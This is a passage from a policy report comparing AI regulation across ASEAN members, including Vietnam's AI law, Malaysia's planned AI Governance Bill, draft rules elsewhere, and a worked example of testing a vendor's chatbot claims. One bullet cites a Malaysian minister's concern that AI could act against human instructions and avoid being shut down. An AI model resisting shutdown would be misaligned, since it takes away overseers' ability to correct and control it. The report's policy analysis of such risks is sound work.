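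Officials can demand technical documents, order a new assessment, and suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Violators can face criminal prosecution or administrative penalties, but the law leaves the details of the latter to the government. While the bill was still a draft, *Vietnam's draft AI law*, by Baker McKenzie, noted that fines could not be enforced without a separate sanctions decree. Decree 142 has no schedule of fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by AesirX, which sells compliance software.

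The compensation rules may matter more to deployers. If a high-risk system causes damage despite proper use, the deployer pays the victim first and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. This spares victims from having to sue a foreign company, but a Vietnamese bank that deployed the system might have to sue one in California to recover the compensation it paid.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins found that Decree 142 did not clarify how the second requirement applies to services supplied from abroad. Regulators will probably have more influence over the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose the system than over the foreign provider.

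### The transition and the moratorium dispute

Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. They can keep operating in the meantime unless regulators find a risk of serious harm. The law gives new systems no such grace period.

Two days before the law took effect, CCIA (2026), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called on Vietnam to place an 18-month moratorium on its implementation. It argued that companies had too little time to assess major obligations while the implementing rules were unfinished. The consultation had opened on 9 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*, and three days later BSA (2026) had objected that it was extremely short.

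Vietnam did not postpone the law. In May, BSA's *Joint Industry Association Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026) urged the prime minister to take a more proportionate and practical approach. BSA has also proposed an 18-to-24-month transition for new systems, starting from the date the law took effect, because companies might otherwise have to delay products that are ready for launch.

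Decision 33 met part of this demand. Listed systems that began operating before 15 August 2026 must comply by 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance, and by 1 March 2027 in other sectors. Systems launched in the six months after 15 August must also comply by 1 March 2027. The deadline for a bank that launched an automated lending model in July 2026 is therefore six months later than for one that launched in October.

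The companies had a good case for delaying the rules on high-risk systems, since nobody could prepare an assessment properly before knowing which systems needed one. Their case for delaying everything was weaker, because telling patients that they are talking to a machine doesn't take 18 months of preparation. If the moratorium had run from the day the law took effect, it would have ended on 1 September 2027, the deadline that existing health, education and finance systems already had.

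Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, accepts that companies may need more time but argues that governments should attach conditions to it. The paper says that banks and hospitals should meanwhile keep the supplier's account of what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support those claims, along with records of their own tests with local customers, languages and data. Contracts should require notice of model updates, prompt incident reports and cooperation with inspectors, and give the buyer the right to suspend use. If a supplier refuses to disclose enough, the institution should test more, narrow its use of the system or reject it.

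Kashyap's example is Singapore's central bank, which published good practices on AI for banks in 2024. The central bank cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but its inspectors can ask about them. This approach would work best where a strong supervisor already exists, and small hospitals may struggle to get such terms from large suppliers. The approach could still be useful after the transition ends, because the loan model with human approval is probably outside the high-risk class, so Vietnam's AI law may never require the bank to keep such records for it.

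### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine, suspension or recall under the law appears to have become public. The labelling and incident rules have applied since May, but the main deadlines for high-risk systems are still ahead.

Decree 142 gave owners of existing systems until the end of June to submit a notice and a transition plan through an online portal. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had still not opened and that the government had announced no formal alternative. Without a working portal, officials could hardly penalise companies for missing the deadline.

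Part of the law's implementation has involved controlled trials. In October, Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reported that Vietnamese generative AI systems could enter the legal testing scheme if they met its conditions. Good results there can count towards a conformity assessment or reduce a company's other duties. The first real test of enforcement will come after 1 March 2027, when inspectors can ask operators of autonomous vehicles and traffic systems for their assessments.

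### ASEAN guidance and interoperability

Vietnam's law is compatible with ASEAN's guidance, which gives precedence to national law. The law's principles of human control, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability closely resemble those of the 2024 Guide. However, Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* traces many of the law's concepts to the EU's AI Act. Vietnam has kept ASEAN's broad aims but pursues them through binding rules rather than voluntary guidance. Its narrow high-risk list also leaves out some uses that the Guide would treat as high-risk.

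Vietnam still supports common guidance for the region. At an August 2026 forum on the use of AI in making and applying laws, one of its deputy prime ministers urged ASEAN to develop principles for using AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026).

Interoperability matters to companies because it lets them meet several countries' rules with the same tests and documents. Decree 142 helps by recognising equivalent international technical documentation and letting a data protection assessment replace or form part of the risk dossier. The law also encourages international recognition of conformity assessments. A company that has tested its product in Singapore could probably reuse much of the evidence in a Vietnamese self-assessment.

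It would still have to classify the product under Vietnamese rules, notify the ministry if the risk is medium or high, and use a recognised assessor if the product needs certification. Paperwork prepared for the European law may not satisfy the Vietnamese one, because Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) found many discrepancies between the two laws despite their similar terms.

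An agreement with Singapore on recognising assessors would be a practical first step, since Vietnam's law requires assessments and Singapore has accredited testing firms. Regulators could accept one another's security tests fairly easily. They should be more careful about accepting tests of credit models, because a test on borrowers in Singapore would show little about how a model treats farmers in the Mekong Delta.

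## Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines: guidelines and draft laws

Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines have a combined population of roughly 500 million, nearly three-quarters of ASEAN's total. As of early December 2026, none appears to have a general AI law in force, as Vietnam does. All four have published guidance, and politicians or officials in each have proposed binding rules. Malaysia is closest to a law, with a government bill due in parliament by the end of March 2027.

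### Malaysia

Malaysia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation published its National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics in September 2024, seven months after ASEAN ministers endorsed the 2024 Guide. The guidelines are voluntary and give separate advice to AI users, to policymakers and organisations, and to companies that design or supply AI. Their seven principles are fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness.

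Malaysia's current binding rules are general laws covering areas such as personal data and communications. The government can act forcefully under these laws, as it did when it restricted the chatbot Grok in January 2026, but it usually acts after a product has caused trouble. Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo wants the planned AI Governance Bill to add preventive rules to the existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). For example, prosecutors can already charge a fraudster who fakes a bank manager's voice, and a preventive rule could also require the company that makes the voice software to build in safeguards.

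The bill will cover AI systems throughout their lifecycle, along with the organisations that develop and deploy them, as The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reported in July. Since then the ministry has described several parts of it:

- High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).
- Developers of chatbots for children would have to assess risks regularly and filter harmful content. The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026) reports that they would have to build in these features from the start.
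- The bill would address identity misuse and autonomous systems. In Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, Gobind justifies this by the possibility that AI could act against human instructions and avoid being shut down.
- An incident reporting mechanism would help the government find patterns of risk and improve safeguards, Gobind told parliament on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

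Two of these go well beyond ASEAN's guidance. The Expanded Guide treated loss of control as a longer-term concern, while Malaysia's government wants to legislate on it now. The Expanded Guide also barely discussed users' attachment to chatbots, whereas Gobind told parliament that Malaysia would monitor risks including children's emotional dependence on AI companions. He said the country was also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk areas.

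Incident reporting is probably the most useful part of the bill for other ASEAN members, because Vietnam already has a compulsory system that Malaysia could match. Gobind plans to connect the mechanism to existing channels, with the health ministry handling mental health and the women and family ministry handling social protection. That avoids creating a second bureaucracy, but the bill will still have to specify which office a hospital should call, the deadline for a report, and whether a near miss counts. If Malaysia and Vietnam define a serious incident differently, a company selling the same chatbot in both countries will need two reporting procedures.

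In September, Gobind expected to table the bill that quarter or by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October he expected to table it in early 2027, the later end of that range. Both houses must then pass it, and companies will probably need implementing rules before they can prepare. Companies in Vietnam complained about having to prepare for duties before the details were final, which suggests that Malaysia should publish its list of high-risk uses early.

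Responsibility has shifted towards the Digital Ministry, which is drafting the bill. The National AI Office, which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched in December 2024, works under that ministry and coordinates national AI policy. The government is developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute under a body called AI Malaysia. Xinhua reports that the institute will research and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for different sectors. Malaysia leads the work on ASEAN AI Safe, so the regional network could draw on the institute's technical staff if the government funds enough of them.

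Anwar has been more combative about foreign suppliers than Singapore's ministers have. At the ASEAN summit in Manila in November, he warned against letting global technology corporations dictate how AI develops and is governed, and called on members to keep their data independent (The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026)). But Malaysia also wants those corporations to invest, particularly in data centres. The bill will show how far the government is willing to go when a foreign developer objects to a test or refuses to share documents.

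### Indonesia

In December 2023, Indonesia's communications ministry issued Circular 9 of 2023 on AI ethics, addressed to companies that program AI and to public and private operators of electronic systems. It lists nine values: inclusiveness, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, protection of personal data, sustainable development, and intellectual property. The circular is guidance and has no penalties of its own.

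Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, published guidance on AI governance for banks in 2025. In July 2026 the Ministry of Creative Economy was drafting guidelines for creative businesses, according to Antara News' *Indonesia drafts AI guidelines for creative economy sectors* (2026).

Indonesia's most relevant binding rule is in its Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which lets people object to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. If the bank in the earlier loan example were in Jakarta, an applicant could object to a refusal made by the model alone. The word "solely" creates the same difficulty as Vietnam's exemption for loans that credit officers approve independently, because a cursory approval might be enough to avoid the rule.

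#### Two presidential regulations

In June 2026, Indonesia's communications ministry sent the State Secretariat drafts of two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029. According to *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026), the drafts set broad principles while trying to attract investment in talent and infrastructure. Three weeks later, *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (CNN Indonesia, 2026) reported that the government was still preparing both. It is unclear whether President Prabowo Subianto has since signed either.

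The roadmap mainly sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI, especially in the president's priority programmes, which include a $15 billion free-meal scheme (Widianto (2026), in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). An agency might, for example, use a model to look for false invoices from caterers. An honest caterer could lose its contract because of a wrong result, so the agency would need to measure the model's error rate and give caterers a way to appeal. If the roadmap takes effect before the ethics rules, agencies could buy and deploy systems before they have common instructions for checking them.

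Even if signed, the presidential regulations could direct ministries but would rank below statutes and could not create criminal penalties. *The Jakarta Post* argued in an editorial, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), that relying only on executive orders and decrees was "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology. In June, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, had stressed the urgency of AI-specific regulation (Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026)). In October, her deputy, Nezar Patria, urged strict risk mitigation in finance and healthcare (Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026)).

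#### A bill without a draft

Indonesia is still at the beginning of work on an AI statute. Commission I, the parliamentary committee for communications, was reported on 17 November 2026 to have asked for an AI bill on the national legislative programme for 2027. According to Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, the chair of the legislation committee, Bob Hasan, said that the bill could go on the short-term list only if its accompanying academic study was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list. Commission I also has bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting to finish, so an AI law before 2028 looks unlikely.

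The commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore, which he said had detailed legal frameworks for AI. Neither has a general AI law, so Vietnam would have been a better example. If parliament believes its neighbours have already legislated, it may rush or copy the wrong things.

#### The call for a shared ASEAN framework

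At the Asia Economic Summit in June 2026, Meutya urged ASEAN members to develop a shared framework for governing AI, according to Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). Her main concern was that unequal access to AI could widen inequality within and between countries. She also wanted governments to keep control of data and ensure that models account for local languages and values, but she did not want them to slow AI development.

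ASEAN already had two guides and a roadmap when she spoke, but her concerns suggest some things another framework could add. The existing guides include advice on language data but do not set out how to share the cost of collecting it, and they contain little about what a country without computing power or specialists can expect from its neighbours. A framework would add something new if it dealt with those problems, but not if it only restated principles of transparency and accountability. In that case, Indonesia would be asking ten other governments to negotiate a framework that added nothing new while its own ethics regulation was still unsigned.

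### Thailand

Thailand had AI guidance before ASEAN did. The cabinet approved national AI ethics guidelines in 2021, and in 2023 the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), under the digital ministry, published guidelines for executives. According to PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026), ETDA advises organisations to set up an internal structure for overseeing AI, write a strategy that includes plans for handling risks, and supervise each system from the data that go into it until the service ends. Covering the end of service is useful because when the hospital with the medical chatbot stops using it, someone has to decide what happens to the patients' conversations.

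ETDA also runs Thailand's AI governance centre (AIGPC). PostToday lists the centre's four tasks as developing guidelines and tools, monitoring risks and AI laws, training people in government and business, and advising organisations. The centre offers self-assessment tools, including one that measures an organisation's readiness for AI, and plans a governance sandbox. None of the four tasks involves inspecting or penalising companies. The centre therefore resembles Singapore's support for business more than Vietnam's regulator, though it offers much less testing software than Singapore does.

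Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) drew more than 1,000 people in person and 24,000 online to its AI Governance Week in July 2026. The 51 sessions covered subjects such as impact assessment and system testing. This account comes from a press release, RYT9's *ถอดบทเรียน "AIGW 2026"* (2026), and attendance is a poor measure of how organisations behave afterwards.

#### The status of the AI bill

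Thai officials have been working on AI legislation since at least 2022, when two drafts were in circulation, one to regulate businesses that use AI and the other to promote innovation. In 2025 ETDA consulted the public on principles for a single law. The principles would have left sector regulators to decide which uses to ban or treat as high-risk. For example, the central bank could have drawn up the list for lending, and the health authorities the list for hospitals.

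A newer draft may be tougher on liability. In September 2026 the software company Veeam said a draft AI Act, then open for public comment, proposed strict liability (RYT9's *Veeam นำเสนอ Agentic AI Governance*). Under strict liability, a patient harmed by a chatbot would have to prove only that the system caused the harm, not that anyone had been careless. This would help patients, who rarely have access to a supplier's test records. But Veeam sells tools for complying with such rules and has an interest in making them sound demanding, so its description is weak evidence of what the draft contains.

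Thailand's AI bill had most probably not received cabinet approval by late October. On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills that it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) names all seven that had not yet reached parliament, and the AI bill isn't one of them. It names only some of the 32 in parliament, so the AI bill could be among the rest, but that is unlikely because in mid-November PostToday still described ETDA as pushing for the country's first AI bill. After cabinet approval, the bill would still need legal review by the Council of State and votes in both houses.

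Until then, organisations have to follow general laws such as the Personal Data Protection Act. Bills on liability for defective goods and on electronic transactions are before the House of Representatives. Either could affect AI products before a dedicated law does, depending on how its final text treats software.

#### Using existing laws first

Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of Thailand's securities commission, thinks the country should not hurry to regulate AI. In PostToday's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026), he proposes using existing laws for immediate problems such as fake voices in scams and discrimination in hiring. He would also set standards according to risk, promote Thailand's position in digital trade negotiations, and have officials regularly review the rules with companies, academics and civil society. He regards Singapore as the closest model because its guidance is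 practical and easy to change.

Pachara's best point is that a law that defines AI too broadly burdens harmless systems, such as those in games, while one that defines it too narrowly leaves dangerous systems unregulated. A list of high-risk systems like Vietnam's is one way to avoid this problem, but it misses any system not on the list.

Pachara's proposal works better for fraud than for discrimination. Victims of a voice scam know that something has gone wrong and can go to the police, but rejected job applicants can seldom tell whether they were discriminated against, so a law that depends on complaints will miss most cases. Thailand could use existing laws against fraud and still require employers to keep test results to help detect discrimination. Pachara was giving his own view, not government policy, but because the bill is moving slowly, Thailand is already following something close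 to his proposal.

### The Philippines

The Department of Trade and Industry published the Philippines' first national AI roadmap in 2021 and an updated strategy in July 2024, together with plans for a Center for AI Research. These are mostly about investment, skills and research. The National Privacy Commission gave more specific guidance in December 2024, in an advisory on how the Data Privacy Act applies to AI systems that process personal data.

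The advisory has more force than ASEAN's guides because it interprets a law that the commission enforces. A Philippine bank that ignores it may be breaking the Act. The Act also gives people the right to know when a decision that significantly affects them will be based solely on an automated process. As in Indonesia, this rule might not apply to a bank's lending model if a loan officer signs off on the decision.

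The Philippine Commission on Elections also set a binding rule before the May 2025 vote, requiring candidates to disclose their use of AI in campaign material. The rule was narrow, but it shows that an agency can act under its existing mandate without a general AI law.

#### Competing bills

Members of the Philippine Congress have filed many AI bills, which differ mainly in the problem they address. House Bill 7396, from 2023, would have created an AI development authority, and House Bill 9448 would have restricted employers from replacing workers with AI. Both lapsed when the previous Congress ended in mid-2025. In the current Congress, Senator Pia Cayetano's Senate Bill 25 would regulate AI systems and establish a national AI commission. Other members have proposed measures on particular harms such as deepfakes.

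The Philippine Congress does not appear to have passed a general AI law by early December 2026. Both chambers have to agree on a single text, and any bill that hasn't passed before this Congress ends in mid-2028 will lapse, as earlier bills did. Sponsors would have an easier task if they handled jobs and incident reporting separately, because members who disagree about whether AI threatens call-centre jobs may still agree that hospitals should report serious AI incidents.

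A new commission would also have to fit around the existing agencies. The trade department is responsible for the industrial strategy, the science department funds research, and the Department of Information and Communications Technology handles digital policy and represents the country among ASEAN's digital ministers. The privacy commission enforces the data law. Together they cover most subjects, but none has a clear duty to test AI systems. It is unclear which of the four would investigate if the hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice in Tagalog without leaking any data.

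#### The 2026 chairmanship

The binding regional framework that Speaker Romualdez promised in 2024 did not materialise under the Philippine chairmanship. The idea lost its most prominent sponsor when Romualdez resigned as Speaker in September 2025, before the chairmanship began. The proposal was also awkward because the Philippines had no AI law of its own, so its negotiators would have been asking other countries to accept duties that the Philippine Congress had not agreed to. The year's main binding digital agreement was DEFA, a trade treaty.

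The chairmanship's own AI agenda leaned towards adoption, and its most distinctive item was a 2026 declaration on AI for small firms. Like other ASEAN declarations, it gives those firms no legal rights. The subject is still well chosen, because Fong's main worry about the 2024 Guide was its cost to small firms.

Much of the declaration's value will therefore depend on whether officials turn it into materials that a firm without a lawyer can use. A standard contract clause on disclosure, in every national language, would help, as would a shorter version of the Guide's 39 questions for businesses that only buy AI. Training courses and encouragement to adopt chatbots would increase AI use without making it safer. Singapore already plans to invest in governance toolkits during its year as chair, so it could do this work without a new negotiation.

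### Did the 2024 Guide influence national policy?

All four countries say that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable, and so does the 2024 Guide. This is poor evidence that the Guide influenced them, because a ministry could easily have arrived at the same list without reading it. The OECD adopted similar principles in 2019, the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI date from the same year, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

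Several of these national documents came out before the ASEAN Guide, which limits how much it could have influenced them. Indonesia's circular came out about six weeks before ministers endorsed the Guide. Indonesian officials may have seen drafts during 2023, but the circular's nine values include intellectual property and sustainable development, which are not among the Guide's seven principles. Thailand's ethics guidelines and ETDA's advice to executives also came before the Guide, as did the first Philippine strategy. Malaysia's guidelines came later, but their seven principles were already in the country's AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025.

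A national text would show the Guide's influence more clearly if it used features that are unusual elsewhere, such as the matrix of severity and probability or the three degrees of human involvement. Even then, the drafters might have taken them directly from Singapore, whose framework had both by 2020. Thailand's emphasis on internal structures and on supervising the whole life of a system, for example, resembles Singapore's components as much as the Guide's. A citation would show that officials had read the Guide, though they might have added it after deciding what to write. The strongest evidence would be a provision that changed after February 2024 to match the Guide, with a drafting record showing that the Guide was the reason for the change.

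Recent debates have mostly drawn on models other than the ASEAN guide. Laksono cited Malaysia, Singapore, Europe and the United States as examples for Indonesia, and Pachara cited Singapore as a model for Thailand. Malaysia's planned duties on testing and incident reporting are closer to Vietnam's law and the EU's AI Act than to the ASEAN guide, which has no reporting system.

The Guide could still have had an indirect effect. Officials from all four countries negotiated it and now meet in WG-AI, where they may pick up ideas and vocabulary that they later use without citation. Governments also influenced the Guide, since those with existing principles would have wanted the regional text to fit them. On present evidence, the Guide looks more like a summary of what these four governments already accepted than the cause of their policies. It may have mattered more to members that had no AI principles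 of their own.

| | Guidance | Binding rules in December 2026 | Main bodies | Evidence of the Guide's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | National guidelines, 2024 | General laws. AI Governance Bill due in parliament by March 2027 | Digital Ministry, National AI Office; safety institute in development | Weak: principles were in an earlier roadmap |
| Indonesia | Ethics circular, 2023; sector guidance | Data protection law. Two presidential regulations drafted, signature unclear; AI bill only proposed | Communications and digital ministry | Very weak: circular came before the Guide |
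| Thailand | Ethics guidelines, 2021; ETDA guidelines | Data protection law. AI bill probably without cabinet approval in October | ETDA and its AI governance centre | Weak: similar advice came before the Guide |
| Philippines | National strategy, 2024; privacy advisory, 2024 | Data privacy law. Competing bills in Congress | Trade, science and ICT departments; privacy commission | No clear sign: first strategy came before the Guide |

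## Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste: governing AI with few specialists

About 80 million people live in the five remaining ASEAN members. None of the five had published a national AI strategy by mid-2025, and the six strategies that Chua and colleagues counted all came from other ASEAN members. Brunei has since launched a strategy and has a guide modelled on ASEAN's. Cambodia has several drafts. Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste do not appear to have adopted any general AI policy by December 2026.

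| | Lead ministry for digital policy | AI guidance or strategy | General data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Transport and Infocommunications | Guide, 2025; second edition and national strategy, 2026 | Order of 2025, for the private sector |
| Cambodia | Post and Telecommunications | Draft strategy; draft ethics guideline | Draft |
| Laos | Technology and Communications | None apparent | Law on electronic data, 2017 |
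| Myanmar | Transport and Communications | None apparent | None, though a law on electronic transactions has some data rules |
| Timor-Leste | Transport and Communications | None apparent | None, though the constitution lets citizens see data held about them |

None of the five countries appears to publish a staff count or budget for AI governance. The nearest figures are much broader and don't measure how many people could test an AI system. The *Digital Economy Masterplan 2025* from Brunei's infocommunications ministry (MTIC) counts 3,971 information technology specialists across all sectors in 2024. In Cambodia, a state fund for workers' skills has approved 169 training projects worth $14.28 million, according to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

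### Brunei's guide

The 2024 Guide's influence is clear in Brunei, though it was hard to establish in the larger members. Less than seven weeks after ASEAN ministers endorsed the Guide, Brunei's infocommunications minister promised national guidelines that would align with it, according to The Scoop's *MTIC to draft guidelines on use of artificial intelligence* (2024). The ministry's regulator, AITI, formed a working group in May 2024 and published the guidelines in April 2025.

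AITI's *Guide on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam* repeats ASEAN's seven principles, with one slightly renamed, and credits the source in a footnote. It takes its definitions of developer and deployer from ASEAN and its three degrees of human control directly from Singapore. One of its examples, an unnamed company that predicts costs for healthcare clients, closely resembles UCARE.AI from the ASEAN use cases. AITI added a request that organisations respect Brunei's national philosophy of Malay Islamic monarchy and the aims of Islamic law. It also addressed the guide to organisations that hire overseas AI suppliers, which is sensible in so small a country.

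According to AITI's *AI Governance and Ethics*, the working group has 25 members from government, industry and academia, and the first draft received 17 public responses. A second edition in April 2026 added the risks of generative AI and examples from local organisations (The Star, *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices*, 2026).

Brunei relies mostly on its general laws for binding rules on AI. In August 2026 the minister told the Legislative Council that someone who uses a deepfake to obtain money can already be prosecuted for fraud, so a special AI offence is not always necessary. According to the same answer (Majlis Mesyuarat, *Answer for Oral Question PL178*, 2026), the national cybersecurity agency had added AI security to its code for critical infrastructure and was about to publish a guideline on generative AI, agents and autonomous systems, with advice on responding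 to incidents. Brunei may therefore soon have more specific guidance on agents than ASEAN does.

AITI also enforces the Personal Data Protection Order, whose main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Watch. Like Vietnam's science ministry, AITI both promotes an industry and supervises it. But a state as small as Brunei would struggle to staff two separate bodies, and the people who write the AI guide can at least consult those who handle data complaints.

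The government's larger ambitions include a data centre for AI, a national cloud and a language model suited to Brunei. *Digital Brunei 2030 roadmap launched* (Mohamad, 2026) lists these among the projects planned by 2030, but does not list a testing laboratory.

### Cambodia's drafts

In April 2025, Cambodia's government divided responsibility for AI among several ministries. The post and telecommunications ministry leads on governance and infrastructure, the science ministry on research, and the education ministry on teaching. When UNESCO assessed the country, officials were working on at least seven relevant policies and laws: a national AI strategy, a governance framework, an ethics guideline, a strategy for the telecommunications ministry itself, and laws on data protection, cybersecurity and access to information.

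Cambodia's progress has been slow. The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications circulated its *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) in June 2025, and a year later the OECD's policy database still listed the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) as a draft. The ministry was still collecting comments on its own promotion strategy in April 2026 (Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, *H.E. Sam Sethserey Presided Over the Workshop to Gather Input*, 2026). The data protection bill reached a final consultation on 5 August 2026 but had not yet entered the formal legislative process, according to the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026).

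Outside help partly explains the number of drafts. The European Union's delegation co-chaired the August workshop, and the bill follows European data protection law. In April, the science ministry launched a separate framework for AI governance that it had worked on with a UN commission (MISTI, 2026). In July, Cambodia became one of 29 founding members of an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai (Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026)). Each partner brings expertise that the ministries need, but also another set of principles for the same few officials to reconcile. People UNESCO consulted complained of fragmented governance, low AI literacy and a shortage of skilled staff across ministries.

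Cambodia's Academy of Digital Technology has trained about 13,000 civil servants in digital skills. It has also collected some 500 million tokens of Khmer text (a token is a word or part of one) and 4,000 hours of audio, which could help developers build better Khmer AI systems. Testing those systems would also require questions with agreed answers, which are much harder to collect.

### Laos and Timor-Leste

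Laos has had a law on electronic data since 2017 but does not appear to have an AI strategy or guide. In June 2026 its technology ministry and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began a project to speed up digital transformation. According to Cambodian Times' *Laos steps up efforts to accelerate digital transformation*, the opening event was meant to introduce officials from several ministries to the project's priorities and investment needs. Chua and colleagues list only one contributor from an organisation in Laos, and that person works for UNDP, not the government. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits a country where much of the expertise comes through foreign aid.

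Timor-Leste is at an even earlier stage. It has a 2024 decree-law on electronic commerce and signatures but no general data protection law. It joined ASEAN after ministers had endorsed both AI guides, so it had no vote on them. Its officials now have to catch up on ASEAN agreements in every field, and those who work on AI must also find time for customs, aviation and fisheries. Laos and Timor-Leste could realistically start by each naming one official in the digital ministry to keep a list of the AI systems the government uses.

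### The distance from Singapore

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments on how ready they are to use AI in public services. In 2024 Singapore came second in the world, with about 84 points out of 100, and all five of these states ranked far below it. The index covers strategies, infrastructure and the strength of the technology sector. It is less informative about testing, and a government could improve its rank without having anyone who can check whether a chatbot is safe. In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*, the telecommunications ministry credits Cambodia's improved rank to achievements such as a research centre, a skills roadmap, several draft laws and a translation tool. The ministry expected the country to climb further after opening a data centre and releasing a Khmer language model.

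The UN's index of online government is a better guide to whether ministries can run a digital service. In 2024 Cambodia scored 0.58 out of 1 and ranked 120th of 193 countries, while Singapore scored 0.97 and ranked third. The index combines online services, telecommunications and education, so it does not measure AI testing either.

More than nine in ten people are online in Singapore and Brunei, compared with 60.7% in Cambodia in 2023. These figures indicate how many people could use a chatbot, but they are national averages and don't show differences within a country. UNESCO's latest comparison of Cambodian towns and villages dates from 2017. Internet access is also a poor measure of capacity to govern AI, since Brunei matches Singapore on access but, unlike Singapore, has no AI safety institute.

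Counting data protection laws can mislead too, because some laws leave out public agencies. Drew Network Asia's *ASEAN Guide to Data Protection Cybersecurity* (2026) lists Brunei's order as enacted in 2025 and Cambodia's law as upcoming. But Brunei's order governs private organisations, as AITI's *PDP Essentials Infokit* (2026) explains, and so did the Cambodian draft that UNESCO examined. Singapore's Act also leaves out public agencies, but a separate statute covers their handling of data, while Brunei has an internal policy for government data. Under the Cambodian draft, patients at a state hospital would gain little protection if the hospital misused their records.

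The number of AI researchers would be more relevant, but none of the five countries appears to publish one. Such counts usually rely on academic papers, so they include professors who have never tested a product and omit engineers who test them daily. A more useful statistic would be how many government employees had tested an AI system in the past year. The available figures still suggest a wide gap. Singapore's target of 15,000 AI practitioners, set in 2023, is nearly four times the number of technology specialists of every kind that Brunei recorded.

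### Checking a vendor's claim

Suppose Cambodia's health ministry wants to buy the Vientiane hospital's chatbot for its own hospitals, and the vendor claims it refers 95% of patients with emergency symptoms to a doctor. The numbers in this example are invented.

The ministry can do a good deal of checking with two doctors, a procurement officer and a spreadsheet. The officer needs no technical training to ask which version the vendor tested, in what language, on how many questions, and who marked the answers. If the test was in English, the 95% figure is poor evidence of how well the system works in Khmer.

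The doctors can then run a small test. One writes 100 descriptions of emergencies in the words a Khmer-speaking patient would use, and the other marks the chatbot's replies without help from the vendor. They should write the descriptions in Khmer rather than machine-translate them from English, since a mistranslated symptom could look like a chatbot error. If the vendor's figure holds for these cases, about five replies should be wrong, and fifteen or more would be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. A result that high would give the ministry good reason to reject the claim.

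A perfect result would be less conclusive, because even with no failures in 100 independent cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If hospitals received 10,000 emergency descriptions a year, that would mean up to 300 missed emergencies. The result also applies only to the kinds of emergency the doctor thought of. Before signing, the ministry can ask for the contract terms that Kashyap recommends, such as notice of updates and the right to suspend use.

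It cannot carry out several other checks. Verifying the vendor's own figure would require the original questions and enough access to repeat the test. Someone would also have to try to break the safeguards, check whether the chatbot leaks patients' records, and repeat the work whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. Testing that model for dangerous abilities takes specialists that even most large ministries lack.

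If the vendor refuses to answer, the law gives the ministry little recourse beyond declining to buy. UNESCO found that Cambodia had no special procedure for buying AI and no list of certified vendors, and that its regulators and courts had no dedicated means of obtaining information about how an AI system works.

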